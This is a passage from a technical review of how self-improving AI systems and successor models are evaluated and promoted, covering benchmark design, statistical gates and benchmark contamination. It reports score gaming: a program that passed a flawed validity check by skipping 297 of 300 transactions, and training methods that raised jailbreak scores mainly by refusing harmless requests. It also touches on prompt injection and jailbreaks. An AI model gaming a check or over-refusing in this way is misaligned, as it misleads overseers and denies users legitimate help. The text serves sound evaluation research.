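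The formula also left out speed. The system stopped any run more than twice as slow as the baseline, but otherwise relied on the language-model judge to take speed into account. All five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and processed prompts 41% to 48% more slowly. That is close to Mamba2's speed, but a real drawback for anyone replacing DeltaNet. Autoresearch's five-minute limit would have penalized this slowness automatically. Because of the flattening, further gains in loss and accuracy barely changed the fitness after about 900 experiments, so the judge's opinion had more influence on which designs became parents. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety, but it gave the least objective part of the score more influence once the candidates were at their strongest.

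A more recent search, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), evaluated 63 candidates and retrained the winner and the human-designed baselines at about 1.3 billion parameters. The winner remained effective, which is good evidence for that design but doesn't test whether the small runs ranked the other 62 candidates correctly.

### Comparing the search methods themselves

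A laboratory that also wants to promote a better proposer needs a score for search methods. Papers usually run each method once, or a few times, and compare the best programs found. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each. On a task that involves planning data broadcasts cheaply, EvoX ranked last on the expected result of a single run and first on the best result of 40. Both rankings are correct, but a user who can run a method only once should choose differently from one who can run it 40 times, so the evaluation has to use the budget that the successor will have.

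The extra runs also exposed a flaw in one of the scores. In a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the score is 1,000,000 / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the schedule's total time. The best program that scheduled all 300 needed 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program scored 21,277 by scheduling three transactions and skipping the other 297. The validity check looked for errors in the order of the transactions but didn't check whether any were missing. The method that produced this program exploited the flaw in only two of its 40 runs, so a smaller study would probably have missed it.

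Unequal token use can also distort such comparisons. In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared evolutionary search with asking the language model for a new program each time. Each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because its prompt included earlier programs. After they gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolutionary search was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was ahead by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem where repeated editing kept improving the results. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, so these margins probably understate its advantage in longer runs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with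 Code Evolution* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in several other domains.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

When the promoted agent will write the next candidates, its own task score measures only part of its value, because an agent may solve many coding problems and still be bad at improving agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, looked for this mismatch in the DGM and a similar system called SICA. They found that the score each system used to choose parents predicted the best result of a parent's descendants rather weakly. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.38 for the DGM and 0.27 for SICA.

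Their alternative scores the whole lineage. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the performance to expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[ max *U*(*a*′) over all *a*′ in *C*(*a*) ]

Here *C*(*a*) is the final clade of agent *a*, *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. Under simplified conditions, including repeatable tests and a fixed number of self-modifications, they prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

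No one knows the true CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. A has the higher individual score (50% to 40%), but B has the higher score when each agent's results are pooled with its children's (93 out of 180, or 52%, to 75 out of 180, or 42%), so the HGM would be more likely to build on B. The pooled score is an average, while the definition uses the maximum. The HGM narrows this gap by testing agents that are doing well more often, which gives them more weight in the average. It also chooses partly at random, so that clades with few results have a chance.

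The estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant. But they calculated each system's correlation from its own run, so they did not test the three measures on the same agents.

The effect on the final agent is less clear. With the same starting agent and 800 task evaluations, the HGM reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the same agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8%, so much of the improvement carried over.

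The main difficulty for a gate is that a new candidate has no descendants, so its pooled score is just its own score. Before deciding whether to promote a proposer, a company could ask each candidate for a few children and score those children, but this would take several times the resources of testing the candidate alone. The HGM uses the lineage only to choose which agent should produce the next child, and it picks the final agent using each agent's own results.

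### Combining several benchmarks

One benchmark rarely covers everything that matters, even for a narrow goal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows what can go wrong and a way to combine several benchmarks. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to fix one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

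The selection set for each fault consisted of three to five benchmarks, or distinct parts of benchmarks, that approached the fault in different ways. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. To put the results on a common scale, the evaluator calculated how much of the available room for improvement the method had used on each benchmark:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

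Each benchmark result was expressed as a fraction of the distance from the baseline, which is the untrained model's score, to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions (the *n*th root of their product, for *n* benchmarks). Chen and colleagues chose it because a method scores zero overall if it leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline.

The choice of mean can change which candidate wins. Take three hypothetical jailbreak benchmarks on which the untrained model scores 40%, 50% and 60%:

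| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, score | 94% | 85% | 62% | | |
| Candidate A, closed fraction | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | **0.55** | 0.32 |
| Candidate B, score | 64% | 75% | 76% | | |
| Candidate B, closed fraction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | **0.43** |

Ranking by arithmetic mean promotes A, which has nearly solved one kind of attack and barely touched another, while ranking by geometric mean promotes B. The choice of mean also changes what the proposer should work on next. Raising A's weakest fraction from 0.05 to 0.10 would lift its geometric mean by 26%, while raising its strongest from 0.90 to 0.95 would lift it by less than 2%. Either change would raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount.

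This sensitivity is a problem when the weakest result is noisy. If benchmark 3 has 200 questions, A's fraction of 0.05 comes from only four more correct answers than the baseline. Two fewer correct answers would cut A's overall score from 0.32 to 0.25. The geometric mean therefore works best when every benchmark is large enough to measure a small gain.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests without the combination. One team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on another, but widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. They then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

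The jailbreak teams also found that refusing more requests, including harmless ones, raises the score. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed far more of the gap than those that passed (95% compared with 43% in one case). One of the methods that failed answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the gate would have promoted models that were safe mainly because they refused too many requests to be useful.

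### Protecting what the score leaves out

Any kind of average suits qualities that the developer wants to improve. A separate veto makes more sense for qualities that a candidate only has to keep, since no gain in honesty should make up for losing the ability to do arithmetic. In the ten-fault study, the evaluator tested each candidate on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected it if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

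This veto was weak because, with 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were so wide that a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the rule applied. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say that the rule excludes a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. A gate meant to provide the stronger guarantee must require evidence that any loss is small, which takes many more questions.

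Three further checks tested whether the score predicted performance in other settings. The first was a hidden benchmark for each fault, stored where the agents could not read it. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The second was Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and length of conversation. The third check applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they still worked.

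These checks were not equally independent. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models, so it was part of the selection process for that choice. They did not use Petri to select anything in these experiments, which makes its results the cleaner test. In a later experiment, they did optimise on Petri. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The resulting model is closer to the kind of successor that researchers in this field worry about, but Petri can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

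The audits also showed that the score was informative mainly in the lower half of the ranking. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though its geometric mean was positive. A middling method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with nearly all the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. Eight methods are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a simple test for any gate: operators can audit some candidates from the middle of the ranking as well as the winner, and if they all do equally well, further gains in the score may not be worth pursuing.

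### When to retire a benchmark

A measure that once predicted real performance can stop doing so. Both the DGM and the HGM used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024. It consists of the 500 problems that remained after software engineers removed badly specified ones from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

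Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

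Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. In that range, a higher score may depend more on guessing the test-writer's intentions than on programming.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce parts of certain problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but that came from a later version of the software. For a gate that chooses between trained models, this contamination is worse than random noise because it favours the candidate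 that has memorised more. It has less effect on a choice between harnesses around a single fixed model, since every candidate has the same memorised material, but the flawed tests still distort that choice.

Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, so even careful users underestimated the errors until someone audited the hard cases. Epoch AI also upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and by default displays only results from the new version. Whoever runs a gate likewise needs to re-evaluate key models whenever the set-up changes, and by default use only the new results.

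The case suggests that developers should stop using a benchmark to promote candidates once faulty questions cause most of the leading candidates' failures, or once candidates can recite the answers. Waiting for a score of 100% would be too late. Developers can check for both signs in advance by auditing the problems that good candidates keep failing and by probing each new model for memorised text. An old benchmark may still be useful for vetoing candidates, since a sudden drop from 80% to 50% would show that something had broken.

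OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although its probes still found some signs of memorisation there, fewer and milder than before. It also pointed to private tasks written by specialists and graded by trained reviewers, which are harder to leak but cost far more to produce. Whichever test is chosen, the incumbent has to be scored on it before any candidate is, because the incumbent's old score no longer provides a threshold.

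## Setting the threshold for a single promotion

Once the candidate and the incumbent have been run on the same test, someone has to decide how big a lead the candidate needs to be promoted. The invoice company required ten more correct invoices, but it chose that number arbitrarily. The right number depends on how often the two programs disagree, how many candidates the company tried, and how often proposed changes help.

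### Counting the disagreements

A paired comparison runs both programs on the same tasks and looks at the results task by task. A task that both solve, or that neither solves, gives no clue about which program is better. The evidence comes from the disagreements. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is a task that only the incumbent solves. As in the earlier invoice example, each disagreement is a coin toss if the two are equally good, so one can calculate exactly how surprising a given record is. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give the one-sided p-value for *w* wins in *m* disagreements:

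*p* = P(at least *w* heads in *m* fair coin tosses)

Statisticians call this the sign test, or the exact McNemar test when the answers are simply right or wrong.

Suppose the candidate alone solves 14 tasks and the incumbent alone solves 6. "Keep if better", the rule that accepts any lead, promotes the candidate. If the two were equally good, each of these 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the candidate would win at least 14 of them about once in 17 tests (60,460 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, *p* = 0.058). A test at the 5% level rejects the candidate, because with 20 disagreements it requires at least 15 wins (*p* = 0.021).

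The test ignores ties, so 14 wins and 6 losses give the same p-value whether the selection set has 50 tasks or 5,000. It also distinguishes between records with the same lead. The first invoice candidate led by 19, which could mean 28 wins and 9 losses (*p* = 0.0013) or 60 wins and 41 losses (*p* = 0.036). Both records exceed the company's margin of ten, but the first is much stronger evidence of improvement.

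The chance that a candidate is no better depends partly on how good the proposals generally are, so a p-value alone doesn't give it. If only 2 proposals in 100 are real improvements and the other 98 change nothing overall, a 5% test will pass up to five of the useless ones on average, so most promotions could be false even if the test catches both real improvements.

### Noise from the questions and from the answers

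Pairing helps because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two models on a random question, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and the last term, the covariance, is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems need to differ by 11 percentage points to reach the usual (two-sided) 5% level if an analyst ignores the pairing, but by only 8 points if the analyst uses it.

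Wang found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is now the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. For 500 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be noise. Two versions of the same agent usually disagree on fewer tasks than two unrelated models do, so smaller gains can be detected.

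Part of this noise comes from the choice of questions, and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another try. Repeating the test and averaging the answers reduces only the noise from the model. Wang found that this was typically the larger part, so averaging is often worth the extra runs. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the detectable difference to 2 to 4 points. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the lead was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging would not help with the invoice reader, because it gives the same answer every time.

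### The best of several candidates

The sign test assumes that the company chose the candidate before seeing the results. But often the proposer writes several candidates, and only the one with the highest score reaches the gate. If eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and their results are independent, there is about a 38% chance that at least one will score 14 wins to 6 or better.

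The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With eight candidates, the winner needs a p-value below 0.00625. For 20 disagreements, this raises the threshold from 15 wins to 16 (*p* = 0.0059).

Choosing the best candidate also inflates its score, which is the winner's curse. Suppose four candidates have the same true score *T*, and each measured score is *T* plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate that comes first is simply the one with the largest error. On average, the largest of four such errors is 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so

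expected score of the winner = *T* + 1.03 × 4 ≈ *T* + 4.1

The best candidate therefore looks about 4 points better than it is. With 16 candidates, the factor is 1.77 and the overestimate is about 7 points. An error of 4 points is realistic for a small test. If a candidate and the incumbent disagree on about 10% of tasks, the standard error of the measured gain is close to √(0.1/*n*), which is 8 points for 16 tasks, 4 points for 64 and 2 points for 256.

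Real differences between candidates weaken the curse, since the winner is then partly the best candidate and only partly the luckiest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the calculation to this case. If the true gains have a standard deviation *s* and the errors a standard deviation *e*, both in points, the expected overstatement is

(1 − *h*²) × √(*s*² + *e*²) × κ, with *h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

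where κ is the factor of 1.03 for four candidates. When *s* and *e* are both 4 points, the winner looks 2.9 points too good.

The bias among accepted candidates is worse when most proposals are harmful. If a candidate is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent and is measured with a standard error of 4 points, "keep if better" accepts it only 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain is on average 6.1 points too high, so the log shows an improvement of about 2 points instead of a loss of 4.

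To test the model, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored the results on 600 held-out tasks. For promotions made in the first round with 16 selection tasks, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 selection tasks, the average was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The averages agree well, but the prediction was sometimes wrong by several points in individual settings.

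A company can avoid the problem by choosing the candidate on one set of tasks and judging it on another. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested a version of this on ordinary classifiers, some of them medical, that had far more test data than most agents have. The rule "keep if better" was wrong in 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates it accepted, depending on the collection of datasets. The errors were concentrated among small gains. When the measured gain was at most half a point, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were no better on new data, compared with 0% to 4% when it was above two points.

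BRIDGE splits the data into three parts, chooses an update on two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain (the 5th percentile) is above half a point. On 11 new datasets, this reduced the share of false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%. Accepting updates with a McNemar test on the same data used to choose them left the share at 12.0%. The double use of the data, which Sunaryono blames for this, can't be the whole explanation, because the share was still 8.9% when the test used separate data. The McNemar test compares the number of correct answers, whereas the study judged updates by F1 score, so the test only partly measured what the study counted as an improvement.

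### A threshold based on earlier proposals

A 5% test applies the same standard to every proposer. If most of a proposer's changes are known to do harm, it makes sense to ask for more evidence, and if most of them help, less will do. Hu and Tang turn this into a formula with three quantities:

- μ is the average true gain of a proposed change, which is negative if most changes do harm.
- *s* is the standard deviation of the true gains, or how much the proposals differ in quality.
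- *e* is the standard error of the measured gain.

Before the test, the best guess at a candidate's true gain is μ. The measured gain should shift that guess, but only by the fraction *h*² defined above, which is small when the test is noisy:

estimated true gain = μ + *h*² × (measured gain − μ)

The company should promote the candidate if this estimate is positive. Solving for the measured gain gives the optimal threshold:

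measured gain > −μ*e*² / *s*²

Hu and Tang estimated these quantities in pilot runs. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote its own instructions for classifying questions, the rewrites after the first round had μ = −7.2 points and *s* = 7.2 points. With an error of 4 points, the threshold is 7.2 × 16 / 51.84 = 2.2 points. With a quarter as many tasks, the error doubles to 8 points and the threshold quadruples to 8.9 points.

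For the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction, μ was +4.9 and *s* was 4.8. The threshold is then −3.4 points, so the company should accept a rewrite even if it scores slightly below the original. A 5% test would require a lead of about 6.6 points in both cases, because it doesn't depend on μ or *s*.

The formula is optimal only if the true gains and the errors follow normal distributions, the errors are independent, and the company knows μ and *s*. In practice, all the candidates in a round are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks, so they share part of their error. Hu and Tang give a longer formula for that case. The threshold maximises the expected gain from one decision on fresh tasks and does not account for the effect on later rounds. Estimates of *s* from a handful of candidates can also be very inaccurate. In one development run, the estimate fell to zero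 and the gate began promoting candidates that had scored below the incumbent. Hu and Tang then added a rule that the measured gain must be positive.

### Betting on each disagreement

The sign test requires the company to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the company instead checks the p-value after every ten tasks and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, each check adds another opportunity for a false promotion, and the overall rate of false promotions will exceed 5%. But running every task is wasteful when a candidate is obviously better after the first 20.

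ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a test that allows the company to stop at any time. It works like a gambler who bets that the candidate is better:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The evaluator runs the candidate and the incumbent on the next task, and skips the task if both succeed or both fail.
3. On each disagreement the gambler stakes half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
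4. If the wealth reaches 20, the gate promotes the candidate at once.
5. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, because a fair coin gives an average multiplier of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, because otherwise they could profit on average by stopping there. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often anyone checks the results. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of falsely promoting any one candidate at or below 5%.

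Eight wins in a row bring the wealth to 25.6, so the fastest possible promotion takes eight disagreements. A record of 14 wins and 6 losses leaves the wealth at 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 4.6, and the gate rejects the candidate unless an early run of wins had already taken the wealth past 20. To be above the threshold after 20 disagreements, the candidate needs at least 16 wins, one more than in the ordinary 5% test, because this test allows early stopping.

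The bets must also be fair given everything that has happened so far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which each outcome on its own is a fair coin toss, but one hidden coin decides all of them. Half the time, the gambler wins every bet, so a test with a threshold of 20 gives a false pass 50% of the time instead of 5%. Something similar could happen if many benchmark tasks came from one software project and a single lucky edit solved them all. The ordinary sign test fails in the same way, so a company should treat such a group of tasks as one piece of evidence.

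ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that improved their own prompts, mostly for school mathematics problems. The gate reused the same 40 tasks, and a separate set of 120 tasks showed whether each accepted change had helped. A change counted as false if accuracy on the 120 tasks did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a bad instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a large and known improvement. With "keep if better", 30% to 42% of the accepted changes were false and 10% to 33% were harmful. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run. In the second experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. "Keep if better" accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, but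 about a third of those changes were false for the two smaller models.

These results clearly show how much damage "keep if better" can do on 40 noisy tasks. They are weaker evidence for betting in particular, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about equally well in both experiments. The planted improvement was also very large, at 57 to 74 points. When ZayxShawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them, while "keep if better" captured all 18 but also accepted some false and harmful changes.

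### Counting a loss for more than a win

A candidate that wins 14 tasks and loses 6 has broken six things that used to work. Users may mind this more than they enjoy the 14 repairs, particularly if they had come to rely on those six. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, build this preference into the gate. SAGE uses an exact binomial test with a fixed number of tasks, where PACE uses bets. If *w* is the number of wins and *ℓ* the number of losses, SAGE accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

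- *w* − λ*ℓ* is positive, where λ is the number of wins needed to make up for one loss.
- The record is significantly better than break-even, which is now a win rate of λ/(1 + λ) among the disagreements.
- The candidate breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

With λ = 1, the second condition is the sign test. With λ = 2, a candidate must win more than two thirds of the disagreements to be worth having. The record of 14 to 6 barely exceeds that share, but its p-value rises to 0.48, because a candidate at break-even would do at least as well about half the time. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate with 20 disagreements would need to win at least 18.

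Wang and colleagues added SAGE to SkillOpt, a system in which a language model edits the written instructions that guide an agent. They ran both versions on five benchmarks with four models, using the same number of proposals. SkillOpt's original gate keeps any edit that raises the average score. On an office-work benchmark, the edits it accepted broke 39% to 46% of the tasks the agent could already solve, and SAGE reduced this to zero. SAGE raised the final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing wins and losses task by task accounted for 6.2 points of this gain, and the significance test added the other 2.5. The results are single scores without error bars, so the average across the 20 combinations is more convincing than any one of them.

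Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. It needs tasks with a clear pass or fail, and it ignores the size of an improvement, so it can miss a small but consistent gain on a graded task. Users have to choose the significance level, the cap on broken tasks and λ using held-out data. As with PACE, the 5% guarantee applies to one comparison between the incumbent and a candidate chosen in advance. A guarantee over a whole run requires more than a strict test at each step.

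### Strict rules over a whole run

PACE and SAGE both outperformed "keep if better" in their own tests. A larger study by Hu and Tang, who wrote down the design and hypotheses before the runs began, found less support for strict rules. Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC) or bank customers' messages (Banking77), or for solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four rewrites, and the gate compared them with the incumbent on the same selection set. Hu and Tang ran every combination of rule and task eight times and measured the real gain on 600 held-out examples.

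The loops' reported scores were badly inflated when the selection set was small. With 16 reused tasks and the "keep if better" rule, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy, depending on the task and model. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points above.

One would expect a stricter rule to help most with 16 tasks, where the noise is worst. The held-out gains, in points, were as follows:

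| Task and model size | Keep if better | Sign test at 5% | Choose on one half, confirm on the other | Threshold based on a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat "keep if better" overall. The threshold based on a pilot ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher), and choosing on one half and confirming on the other ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The sign test promoted only three candidates in 32 runs, none of them harmful, but it missed most of the available improvement on TREC. "Keep if better" made 69 promotions, 19 of them harmful, and still ended well ahead on TREC.

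Strict rules did help when Hu and Tang looked at single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, "keep if better" lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the sign test raised it by 0.06 and PACE by 0.02. The strict rules avoided the loss mainly by accepting very little, since a perfect judge would have raised accuracy by 1.40 points per decision. With 128 tasks, "keep if better" raised accuracy by 0.50 points, about the same as the sign test (0.49) and slightly more than PACE (0.43).

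Hu and Tang suggest that "keep if better" becomes stricter by itself when a loop reuses its tasks, because later candidates must beat the inflated score of an incumbent that got lucky. This effect, which they call lock-in, fits their finding that later promotions overstated their gains by less than the model predicts for fresh tasks (5.2 points compared with 9.7, with 16 tasks), but they did not test the cause directly. The timing of the gains probably matters too. On TREC, the first rewrite of a crude instruction was usually a big improvement and most later ones were harmful, so a gate that rejects the early improvements has few left to accept.

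This study doesn't refute the PACE and SAGE results, because the conditions differed. ZayxShawn planted an improvement so large that 40 tasks were plenty to detect it, and SkillOpt's edits broke many more tasks than its average score showed. Hu and Tang ran PACE itself only on single decisions. In small exploratory runs on TREC with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a related betting test promoted nothing with 16 tasks, but with 64 it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for "keep if better". Their study also covers only written instructions, and results may differ for agents that edit code, where one bad change can do far more damage.

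Using a larger selection set helped more reliably than making the rule stricter, though it did not always help. Going from 16 to 256 tasks raised the gain of "keep if better" on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but required 16 times as much evaluation. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where few rewrites helped. More validation tasks also brought no detectable improvement in the gains from GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts, but they made its reported gains much more accurate. On Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2 points in both cases, GEPA reported a gain of 18.8 points with 16 validation tasks and 2.9 with 256.

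Whatever rule a company uses, it can check the reported gain with relatively few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop with 16 tasks had used, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that is still about as large as the typical gain in those runs.

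### What strictness costs

Suppose a candidate would win 70% of its disagreements with the incumbent in the long run. If the two disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, its expected record is 14 to 6, a gain of 8 points. The table shows how often each rule would miss this improvement:

| Rule, with 20 disagreements | Wins needed | Chance that an equally good candidate passes | Chance that the better candidate fails |
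|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 11 | 41% | 5% |
| Sign test at 5% | 15 | 2% | 58% |
| Sign test at 5%, corrected for the best of eight | 16 | 0.6% | 76% |
| SAGE's test at 5%, λ = 2 | 18 | 0.02% | 96% |

To have an 80% chance of passing the ordinary 5% test, this candidate needs about 40 disagreements, which means about 200 tasks. A candidate that wins only 60% of its disagreements, a gain of 4 points, needs about 160 disagreements, or 800 tasks. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks. Sun and colleagues derive a formula with the same property for the smallest gain that a paired test can reliably detect:

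Δ = √(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

Here *d* is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree, *n* is the number of tasks, and δ is the error allowance for the comparison. With *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the detectable gain is about 12 points for 100 tasks and 1.2 points for 10,000. A smaller δ makes the test stricter, but because δ appears inside a logarithm, making it 1,600 times smaller raises the detectable gain by only about 73%. Keeping the detectable gain the same would take three times as many tasks.

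Sun and colleagues measured this cost in practice. A language model made up to eight proposals a round for 200 rounds, trying to improve a program that classifies forest cover. The table shows the average final gain and the number of false promotions over 30 runs:

| Rule | Gain with 2,000 tasks | False promotions | Gain with 10,000 tasks | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best if it is better | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
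| Sign test at 5% for each candidate | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Sign test at 0.003%, which is 5% divided by 1,600 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |

With 2,000 tasks, the strictest rule lost two thirds of the possible gain, but with 10,000 it lost very little. The dozens of false promotions under the loosest rule hardly affected the final accuracy, presumably because most did little harm. Sunaryono's gate for classifiers also rejected worthwhile updates, keeping only 34% to 80% of those that "keep if better" had accepted.

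A loose rule can be reasonable if mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It makes less sense if a false promotion can do damage that the score doesn't measure, as when the successor will write the next candidates. Hu and Tang's formula counts only expected points of accuracy, so a company worried about such damage should set its threshold higher than the formula suggests, and then test candidates on enough tasks that real improvements can still pass. Even a stricter threshold applies only to the score, however, and *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how such gates can let an agent lose its redundant safeguards.

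## Using the same benchmark for many promotions

A 5% test limits the risk of falsely promoting one candidate that the company chose before seeing any results. A self-improving system may test hundreds of candidates, usually on the same selection set because labelled tasks are expensive. Sun and colleagues identify three sources of false promotions. The system picks the best of several candidates in each round, every new round is another chance to make a mistake, and the proposer designs later candidates using earlier results from the same tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the total number of tests accounts for the first two sources but not the third, which can cause adaptive overfitting, where scores rise because the candidates increasingly fit the particular tasks in the selection set.

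### Why correcting for the number of tests is not enough

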